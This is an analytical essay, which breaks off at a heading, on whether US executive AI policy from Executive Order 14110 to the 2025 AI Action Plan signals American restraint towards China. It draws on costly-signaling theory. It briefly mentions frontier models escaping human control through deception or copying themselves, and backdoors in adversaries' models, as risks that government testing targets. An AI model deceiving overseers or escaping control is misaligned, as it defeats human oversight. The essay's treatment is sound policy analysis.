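# What US Executive AI Policy Tells Beijing About American Restraint: From Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

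## What counts as a signal of restraint from Washington?

Presidents have set most US federal policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely through documents that one president can sign and the next can cancel without Congress. Within 21 months, the US government ordered oversight of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far), cancelled that order, and declared that the country was in an AI race. It is unclear what officials in Beijing could sensibly conclude from this about American willingness to hold back.

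The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump, on the first day of a second term, revoked it through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
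- 23 January 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for it.
- 23 July 2025: the White House published that plan under the title "Winning the Race", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its focus as American supremacy in the race with China.

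It is doubtful that the 2023 order was restraint towards China, and the four documents do not carry equal weight as statements of what the United States will do. The list is therefore weak evidence that the country was ready to restrain itself and then changed its mind.

### Four kinds of document

How easily a new president can reverse a policy depends on how the predecessor made it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* quotes advice to roughly this effect from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff.

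An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has the force of law if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and otherwise has no legal effect. A valid order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it immediately by signing a new order, without consulting Congress or the courts.

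New presidents routinely reverse their predecessors' executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one small labor rule through four presidents. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton cancelled the rule in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama cancelled it again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Donald Trump cancelled the 2023 AI order in the same way, with little ceremony. It was the 59th item on a list, between an order on Covid vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump later counted 78 orders and memoranda on that list in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025).

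Congress can also pass a law undoing an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse the money to carry it out. It rarely changes orders by law. A study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of them.

A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mainly in name. The Justice Department's lawyers hold that a directive's legal force depends on its substance, whatever its title, and a later president can cancel either kind in the same way. The practical difference is that the government must publish executive orders, with some exceptions, but publishes a memorandum only when the president decides that it has general legal effect. National security directives, a related class, are often secret and may stay secret for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). A later president can cancel these just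 as easily, and on 20 January 2025 Trump told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which ones to cancel. Trump has since issued a directive of this class on AI in national security, which the White House's running list of its AI measures, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, dates to June 2026.

The Action Plan is a strategy document with no legal force of its own. *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes it as mainly a set of high-level policy recommendations. Trump also signed three executive orders the day the plan came out, on AI exports, data center permits and "woke AI" in government, and those did bind federal agencies. A president can replace the plan or stop following it without any repeal procedure.

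A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes again by two-thirds majorities over a veto. None of the four AI documents listed above is a statute. A court can strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, but otherwise only a later statute can change it. Congress can also turn an existing executive order into a statute, as it did with several sanctions orders against Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the law.

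### Signals, promises and what they cost

Foreign governments cannot observe a president's intentions directly, so they rely on signals. A signal is an act or statement from which others infer the sender's intentions. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that has studied signaling in AI, warns that some signals are unintentional and that the private companies leading much of AI innovation may have interests at odds with those of their home government. So if an American company holds back a model, Chinese officials learn something about that company but perhaps very little about the White House.

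Some signals are cheap talk, meaning statements that an insincere sender can make as easily as a sincere one. The standard example is "We have only peaceful aims." A costly signal is an act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating.

An honest seller and a crook can both say, at no cost, that a used car runs beautifully. Suppose a one-year warranty lets either of them charge $1,000 more, and that a sound car will need about $200 of repairs in that year and a bad one about $3,000. The honest seller gains $800 by offering the warranty, while the crook loses $2,000, so a warranty gives the buyer some reason to believe the car is sound. The buyer would learn nothing from an expense that the crook was also willing to pay. In general, a signal separates the sincere from the insincere when the benefit of being believed is larger than the cost to a sincere sender but smaller than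 the cost to an insincere one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence's work on markets and to the political scientist James Fearon, who adapted it to relations between states.

Reassurance is signaling meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to exploit or threaten it. In a well-known example from arms control, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, and so would have given up much more by withdrawing them than a leader with no such plan. Western governments could therefore learn more from the withdrawal than from speeches about peace.

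A credible commitment differs from a signal in that it is a promise the other side has reason to expect will be kept when breaking it becomes tempting. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars often confused commitment with signaling until Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated costs that leaders incur up front from costs that they will face later if they back out. An American president who sincerely wants restraint, and accepts costs to prove it, can send an honest signal without making a credible commitment, because the president has no power over what a successor signs.

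A treaty helps rivals judge each other's restraint because they have written down what each must do, have often agreed on inspections, and know in advance what would count as a breach. The United States and China have no treaty limiting frontier AI, so each government has to judge the other largely from unilateral acts and statements, and any mutual restraint may have to start with those.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long argument among scholars of international relations about whether governments can credibly signal benign intentions. Offensive realists hold that governments must assume the worst about each other's intentions, which leads to competition even when neither side wants it. Their opponents hold that two governments with benign aims should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it would be reckless to try. The wording and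 design of an American president's gesture matter very much if the opponents are right, but hardly at all if the realists are, because no prudent government in Beijing would rely on it.

### Three meanings of holding back

A state shows restraint, in the sense that matters to a rival, when it deliberately forgoes, delays or limits an AI capability or use that it could otherwise pursue. People debating AI policy often confuse this with ordinary regulation.

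A government may regulate its own companies to protect its own public without restraining itself against rivals, just as a country that requires crash tests for cars has not agreed to let foreign carmakers win. Most of Biden's order seems to be regulation of this kind. At the start, Biden named the dangers of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, stifled competition and risks to national security. A few lines later he wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". He mentioned rival countries once in the order's eight guiding principles, when he undertook to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", which was an offer to talk that involved no concession.

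A government can also show restraint by slowing its own country's progress, for example by capping the computation that developers may use in training, delaying a new generation of models, or leaving a military application unbuilt. Such a step counts as restraint towards China even if nobody in Washington had China in mind, because it leaves the American lead smaller than it could have been.

A government can also build as fast as it can and still promise a rival not to exploit the lead. For example, it could promise not to use AI to attack the other side's nuclear command systems. Such a promise limits only how the leader uses the capability, so the leader gives up less than it would by slowing down, but the rival will find the promise harder to believe than a slowdown.

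Only the slowdown and the promise are restraint towards China, though the distinction is not perfect, since heavy testing requirements could also slow developers down. CSET counts licensing and registration requirements for AI among its examples of costly signals, so a reporting rule might qualify too. But such a rule would not necessarily signal restraint towards China. Companies bear most of the expense, and a government that wanted both safe products at home and a large lead abroad would be quite willing to impose the rule.

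Chinese analysts might still learn something from domestic rules. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic choices can influence their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy decisions do. But regulating AI at home would be evidence of restraint abroad only if leaders who do it were more likely than others to hold back against a rival. They might be, because a president who takes the dangers of AI seriously has one more reason to want a slower race. In Biden's case the link looks weak, because the order plainly paired safety with leadership.

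If the 2023 order was not restraint towards China, then Trump did not withdraw any such restraint by revoking it. The revocation is better evidence of how long an American AI policy can be expected to last when it is set by executive order.

### Three tests

Three questions help to sort strong signals of restraint from weak ones.

One test of a signal is whether it would cost an insincere sender more than the deception is worth. A token cost may not be enough. In experiments on four kinds of costly signal, Quek found that for three of them a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and that credibility jumped only when the cost was high.

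A signal of restraint must be visible to the rival, because secret restraint, though it may be real, reassures nobody. Chinese officials could read Biden's order as soon as the White House released it, but they could not read the safety reports that American companies sent to the US government under it. They also cannot read classified directives.

Another test is how hard a step is to reverse. A president can ignore a strategy document and revoke an executive order or memorandum with a signature, but reversing a statute takes an act of Congress. Physical steps also vary in how hard they are to reverse. Gorbachev's withdrawals do well on all three tests because they removed forces that an attacker would have wanted, American satellites could watch the tanks leave, and bringing them back would have taken time and been visible.

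The tests can conflict, because a gesture that is hard to reverse is also dangerous if the rival cheats. A president may prefer an executive order because it is easy to withdraw if China does not respond in kind, but that also gives Chinese officials a reason to discount it.

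## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what did its revocation remove?

Executive Order 14110 required a few companies to tell the US government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. It did not require them to stop, slow down or ask permission. By the time Trump revoked it, the Commerce Department had collected this information once, through a survey, and had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring regular reports, so the revocation changed rather little in practice.

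### What companies had to report

Most of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register give instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered the duties of frontier developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined such a model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and was good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

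Each company had to describe its current and planned training runs, including how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how it guarded them, since anyone who steals the weights can use the model. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and explain what it had done about any problems.

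The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report test results only if they had already tested for a few dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward defense needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose their work. A Mercatus Center paper singled out the use of a Cold War law in an order that also dealt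 with algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

The choice of law affected how officials justified the reports. When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that American arms makers would need to build frontier models into their products to stay internationally competitive. It wanted the reports partly to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of such models. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, so that the defense industry could prepare for foreign adversaries who might steal or misuse them.

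A Chinese official who read this could reasonably have seen the reports as preparation for military competition. The wording is an imperfect guide to what Biden's officials cared about most, because lawyers who rely on the Defense Production Act have to connect a measure to defense. But the published wording contains no hint that the United States meant to hold back.

### The line at 10^26 operations

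Biden told the Commerce Department to decide which models and computers the duties would cover. In the meantime, he set compute thresholds, so the duties applied to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

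Engineers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For every token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

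6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line. If the developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would have nothing to report, although the model would probably be almost as capable.

The result also depends on how the developer counts operations. Computers often do a multiplication and an addition together, and a developer who counted each such pair as one operation would get 6 × 10^25 for the larger run, which is below the threshold. Commerce's proposed rule specified that each pair counts as two operations.

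The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. The rule applied to any cluster in a single data center that had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 11 to 12 days. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 29 days. The rule therefore covered anyone with the hardware to train a reportable model in roughly a month.

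Commerce estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. It expected the number of companies to grow, and planned to update the thresholds, which might keep some companies out. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all. One weakness, as the example above shows, is that computation is at best a rough proxy for danger. Its practical advantage is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

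### Foreign customers of American clouds

In section 4.2, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own test, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Many foreign customers rent through resellers abroad, so the cloud companies would also have to cut off any reseller that did not pass on the same information. Resellers would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

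Biden used a different legal basis here, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. Barack Obama had declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. Biden built on an order that Trump had signed under that emergency on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

This part of section 4.2 would have affected Chinese developers most directly. It would have let them keep renting American computers while ensuring that the US government knew about their largest training runs. A government could want this kind of surveillance of a rival whether or not it meant to restrain itself.

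### A duty to report, and nothing more

Under Section 4.2, a company could use any amount of computation to train a model, without a license and without waiting for the government to read its reports. If a red-team test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to disclose the result and describe any fix, but the section did not forbid it to release the model. Biden could perhaps have used the reports as grounds for stricter rules, but he never issued any.

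Elsewhere in the order, Biden tried to speed up American AI. He promised to attract the world's AI talent to the United States, "not just to study, but to stay", so that the technologies of the future would be "made in America". Many of the world's AI researchers come from China, so this was also a competitive step. He also gave the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

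The order does badly on the tests of cost, visibility and reversibility. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, about two and a half full-time jobs. Quek's experiments suggest that a burden this small adds little or no credibility beyond that of a statement alone.

The companies' reports were not public, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish what companies report under it unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. So if an American company had found something alarming and delayed a model because of it, Beijing would have learned this only if the company chose to announce it. Trump was able to reverse the order with one line, 448 days after Biden signed it.

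### Chips before, a memorandum after

On 17 October 2023, 13 days before Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department tightened the controls on selling advanced AI chips to China that it had introduced in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips to stay within the 2022 limits. The new rule covered those as well. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a four-year effort by the Biden administration to hobble China's access to advanced chips while keeping the American lead.

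The chip controls were meant to slow Chinese developers, while the order left American developers free to go as fast as they liked. Together, the two policies widened the gap between the countries, and officials in Beijing had to deal with that effect whether or not anyone in Washington had planned the policies as a pair.

The controls also cost far more than the reporting rule. American chipmakers lost sales in one of their largest markets, and the US government accepted that loss. If more expensive policies are better evidence of a government's intentions, a Chinese analyst in autumn 2023 should have given more weight to the chip rule, which suggested that the US was determined to stay ahead.

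The memorandum on AI in national security that Biden signed on 24 October 2024, also known as NSM-25, had the same aim. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that Order 14110 had called for it. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it adopted AI with "responsible speed". He told agencies to bring in foreign AI specialists faster, streamline permits for data centers and power lines, and protect American AI from foreign spies. The memorandum also provided for voluntary safety testing of frontier models, which the AI Safety Institute, a small office within NIST, would arrange with the companies. A classified annex dealt with how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

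Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, saw the memorandum as proof that the Biden administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously. That seems right, so policy changed less than tone did in January 2025.

One part of the October 2024 package does look like restraint. In a framework that accompanied the memorandum, the White House barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. A rival might value this limit on use, but the United States gave up little by adopting it, since few American commanders wanted to hand over those decisions and the Pentagon had already made the same commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

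### Daniels on the order as a signal

Owen Daniels, a researcher at CSET, discussed the order in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 December 2023. According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), he stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking. His reason, given in the op-ed's subtitle, is that governments can avoid dangerous miscalculations about AI by making their intentions plain.

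This is a good argument for sending signals, and the order may have sent a useful one. It showed Beijing that the US government considered some AI systems dangerous enough to monitor, including systems that might escape human control. Chinese officials with the same worry could have taken that as a reason to talk. But a government can worry about a technology and still want it first, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

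Two months before the op-ed, Daniels co-wrote the CSET report on signaling, which warns that leaders who send several signals at once may find that the signals contradict each other. It advises them to make each signal part of a coherent strategy. As reassurance to China, a safety order in the same month as tighter chip controls was close to a textbook case of contradiction, though it was coherent enough as a strategy for staying ahead while managing risks at home.

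### Too heavy or too light?

Americans disagreed about how much the order demanded. Two days after the signing, Stout (2023) criticized it in *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* for seeing dangers everywhere. *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* condemned the order as premature, pessimistic, and a clear case of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules meant to control them.

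Others thought the order was weak, including Strether (2023) in *Biden’s Weak and Patchy Executive Order “Regulating” AI*. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a collection of responses from late 2023, found that people worried about AI were cautiously optimistic, while some of those who were not worried were "unhinged" in their opposition. It describes the order as little more than requests for government reports and some very mild reporting duties for a few giant corporations.

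The compiler had the stronger argument about the reporting duties. The burden was not heavy by Commerce's own figures, at most 15 companies and 5,000 hours a year. Opponents had a stronger case if they were worried about the precedent, because Biden had shown that a president could use a defense law to demand information from AI companies without asking Congress. They could also object to the order's other 30-odd pages, which included plans for AI in housing, hiring and health care. None of these complaints was about losing ground to China by training more slowly, because the order did not require slower training.

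### Which order did the revoking?

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. From then on, anyone in Beijing who followed American politics could see that the order would probably not survive a Republican victory. Commerce published its proposed reporting rule in September, eight weeks before the election. After Trump won, his team again signaled that repeal was coming, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

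Accounts often differ on which document revoked Executive Order 14110. *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives* (Crouse, 2025) attributes the revocation to the Action Plan of July 2025, which came six months after it. Many policy trackers attribute it to Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, an easy mistake because Trump wrote in that order's opening section that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

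The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revokes Order 14110 by number in section 2, item (ggg). The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) has no such clause, and its section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump confirmed that Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025. The White House sent the letter because Biden's order had amended the national emergency over cyberattacks.

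The difference between the two orders affects what one can infer about Trump's motives. In the purpose section of Order 14148, Trump complained about diversity programs, open borders and climate policy, and did not mention AI or China. Read alone, the revocation looks like part of a new president's effort to undo his predecessor's work. Trump introduced the goal of global dominance three days later, in the second order. An analyst who merges the two orders will think that the United States dropped its safety rules to beat its rivals. That may be partly true, but Trump did not give that reason in the order that dropped them.

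### What lapsed and what survived

When a president revokes an order, its instructions lapse, but what agencies have already done under it usually stands until they undo it. Trump therefore used Order 14148 to tell two of his policy councils to review everything done under the 78 cancelled documents. In Order 14179, he told his AI and national security advisers to identify actions under Order 14110 that might get in the way of American dominance. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant every exemption the law allowed until they had done so.

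At first, people outside government could not tell how much the revocation would change. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025), by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, pointed out that companies and agencies had already begun much of the work and that it was unclear which parts would stop.

| What Order 14110 set in motion | Position on 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
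|---|---|---|
| Survey of frontier developers | Sent out in January 2024 | The instruction behind it lapsed |
| Quarterly reports on models and clusters | Proposed in September 2024 | No final rule |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | The instruction lapsed, but the cyber emergency continued |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure development | Published in July 2024 | Voluntary from the start, so no duty lapsed |
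| Rules for federal agencies that use or buy AI (M-24-10 and M-24-18) | In force | Replaced in April 2025 |
| National security memorandum (NSM-25) | In force | Replaced in June 2026 |

The survey was the only time Commerce used the order to make companies report. It sent out the questions on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) records that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke publicly that day about using the Defense Production Act to learn about AI companies' most sensitive projects. The US government kept the information it had collected after the order was revoked.

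The proposed rule would have turned this single survey into a quarterly report, in which a company would have told Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. Commerce also slightly narrowed the definition of a large cluster, raising the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

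The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set a deadline of 11 October 2024 for public comments, and Commerce did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. It does not seem to have issued one since, which is unsurprising because the proposal cited Order 14110 as part of its legal authority. If Biden's officials had finished the rule in time, Trump's officials would probably have had to go through a public procedure to repeal it, which would have delayed them by some months but not stopped them.

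NSM-25 lasted longest, outlasting the order that had called for it by more than 16 months. Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also cancels its "associated guidance", presumably including the framework that contains the rule on nuclear decisions. The White House justified the change in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) by saying that Biden's memorandum burdened the government's adoption of AI with ideological mandates and left the government dependent on single suppliers. Trump's advisers left NSM-25 in place long after the January 2025 order to review such memoranda, which suggests that they did not see it as an urgent obstacle to competing with China.

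The revocation in January 2025 also left intact the legal powers that Biden had used. Commerce's authority to survey companies came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 Obama order, so Trump's officials could have sent frontier developers another compulsory survey the next day. Trump returned to the oversight of frontier models in a June 2026 order, but the scheme it set up is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory license.

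## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan commit the United States to?

The Action Plan does not legally commit the United States to anything. It lists steps that federal agencies should take, mostly to help American companies build AI faster or to keep the technology from rivals. Only the three executive orders that Trump signed on the day of the plan's release bind agencies. The plan is still good evidence of what the administration wanted in July 2025. The 28-page document neither proposes slowing AI development nor promises rivals anything about how the United States would use AI.

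### The text and its legal force

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction begins by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and ends by calling the plan a "roadmap to victory". Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

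The rest of the plan has three parts, which the White House calls pillars. The first covers innovation, including deregulation, research, and the use of AI in government and the armed forces. The second covers data centers, chip factories and electricity, and the third covers exports, export controls and national security risks. Together they list more than 90 recommended actions under 30 headings.

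The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), advised clients that the plan does not require agencies or companies to do anything specific. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who wrote most of the plan, likewise explained in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it sets out what agencies should do, never what they "shall" do. He limited it to steps agencies could take under existing laws and budgets. His office controlled no budget and could not give agencies orders, so he spent about two and a half months persuading them. Each agency had to approve only the recommendations that concerned it.

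A company therefore cannot violate the plan, and it only loosely constrains even Trump's own officials. About 11 months after its release, Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that civil servants and mid-level appointees were carrying it out rather well, but that cabinet secretaries did not consider what it called for when reacting to events. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* predicts that the plan's influence will be limited unless Congress legislates.

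### The three orders of 23 July

The orders set out what agencies "shall" do, often by a deadline. Ball told Statecraft that the provisions with deadlines are the ones agencies actually carry out.

One executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), speeds up approval for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. Trump told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, and told other departments to find federal land for building, including on military bases. He also revoked Biden's six-month-old order on AI infrastructure. Biden had wanted data centers on federal land too, so the two presidents largely agreed that the country needed more computing power and disagreed mainly about the terms on which companies should build.

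Another order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for particular countries, and the government would back the chosen ones with loans, guarantees and investment. The stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Janet Egan, who helped annotate the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025) for the think tank Center for a New American Security, saw this promotion of American technology abroad as a marked change from Biden's heavy reliance on restricting chip exports.

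The last order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It has little to do with China, but in its opening section Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The three orders contain little else that could be called a general policy on limiting what developers build.

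### How the provisions would look to a rival

Most of the recommendations would speed up American AI. The White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder it, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. In the Department of Defense section, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it urged the country to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its "global military preeminence". The department was to set up a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and arrange priority access to cloud companies' computers in a national emergency.

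Ball later told The Cognitive Revolution that this last item was an oblique reference to the military commandeering all the country's data centers in a crisis. He thought readers had missed it because the language was so mundane. A Chinese military planner may have read it more carefully, since the passage mentions preparing for "a significant conflict".

A second group of provisions would deny technology or influence to rivals. The White House proposed exploring location checks built into advanced chips to detect whether they had reached countries of concern. It also proposed having intelligence officials help enforce export controls worldwide. It wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing controls mainly covered complete machines. It also wanted allies to adopt the same controls. If they sold adversaries what American companies could not, Washington should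 respond with tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Under a heading that names China, the plan called for American diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in the United Nations and other international bodies. China published its own action plan on global AI governance three days later.

These measures are recommendations, so they would be costly only once in force, like the chip controls of 2023. Some are also quite tentative, since the government was only to "explore" the location checks.

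The plan contains more safety measures than its title suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a program on keeping AI systems under control and on interpretability, which means working out why a model produces a particular output. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

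The DNA rule is the firmest of these. The White House used the word "require" for it and asked for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. The rule would also benefit China, since an engineered epidemic would spread across borders. But it would apply to laboratories and their suppliers and put no duty on AI developers.

The White House justified the other safety work largely by its value in competition. It argued in the section on interpretability that progress would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". It described the risks in American systems, in the section on evaluating frontier models, as a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It also directed CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and assess the state of the international competition, so Chinese officials could reasonably see CAISI's testing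 as partly intelligence work. More predictable AI in American weapons might make an accidental clash less likely, which would be good for both countries, but it is not restraint because the United States would give up nothing to get it.

### What would count as winning?

The White House told Americans that they must win the race "just like we won the space race", but did not define winning. The text supports at least three meanings, some of which leave much more room for restraint than others.

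Winning could mean reaching some capability first. The comparison with the space race supports this reading, as does the opening of the first pillar, where the White House insists that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". A country that only has to arrive first can delay for as long as its lead lasts. With a nine-month lead, it could spend six months testing a model and still be three months ahead, but with a three-month lead it would lose the race by running the same tests.

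Racing in this sense is also compatible with agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, in January 1967, thirty months before Americans landed on the Moon. AI has no obvious equivalent of the Moon landing, though, so a country that reached one capability first would probably keep racing for the next.

A second possible meaning is the largest market share. The introduction comes closest to a definition in the sentence "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The export order fits this meaning, as does Rubio's wish for the world to continue "to run on American technology", which the White House (2025) quoted when it announced the plan. The White House also encouraged open-weight models because popular ones could become global standards. Anyone can download these models, including developers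 in China, so a government that cared only about its military lead would be unlikely to encourage them.

If winning the AI race means gaining market share, the United States could promise not to use AI against Chinese nuclear command systems without losing customers. Safety testing might even attract buyers, but slowing down might lose them to Chinese models. The emphasis on sales also fits badly with denying China technology, since a seller who wants the biggest market has a reason to sell to China. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noticed a related problem with allies, who may be reluctant to build on American technology while Washington publicly calls for "dominance".

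Lasting military superiority would leave the least room for restraint. The evidence for this meaning is the phrase "military preeminence", Trump's "unquestioned and unchallenged", and the introduction's promise of "economic and military benefits", though the White House's AI website uses almost the same sentence as the introduction with "security" in place of "military". A contest for superiority has no end point, and any useful weapon the United States decided not to build could narrow its lead. It might still accept limits that bound both sides and preserved that lead, or that guarded against accidents.

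The plan's wording and the export order best support the market share meaning, but a reader can find all three meanings in the plan. Ball conceded on The Cognitive Revolution that the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy. He said his own aim was to maximize American primacy and geopolitical power while growing the world economy and bringing other countries in. The ambiguity probably comes more from hurried drafting than from a concealed purpose, but nobody in Beijing could have been sure of that.

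### Does leadership come before safety?

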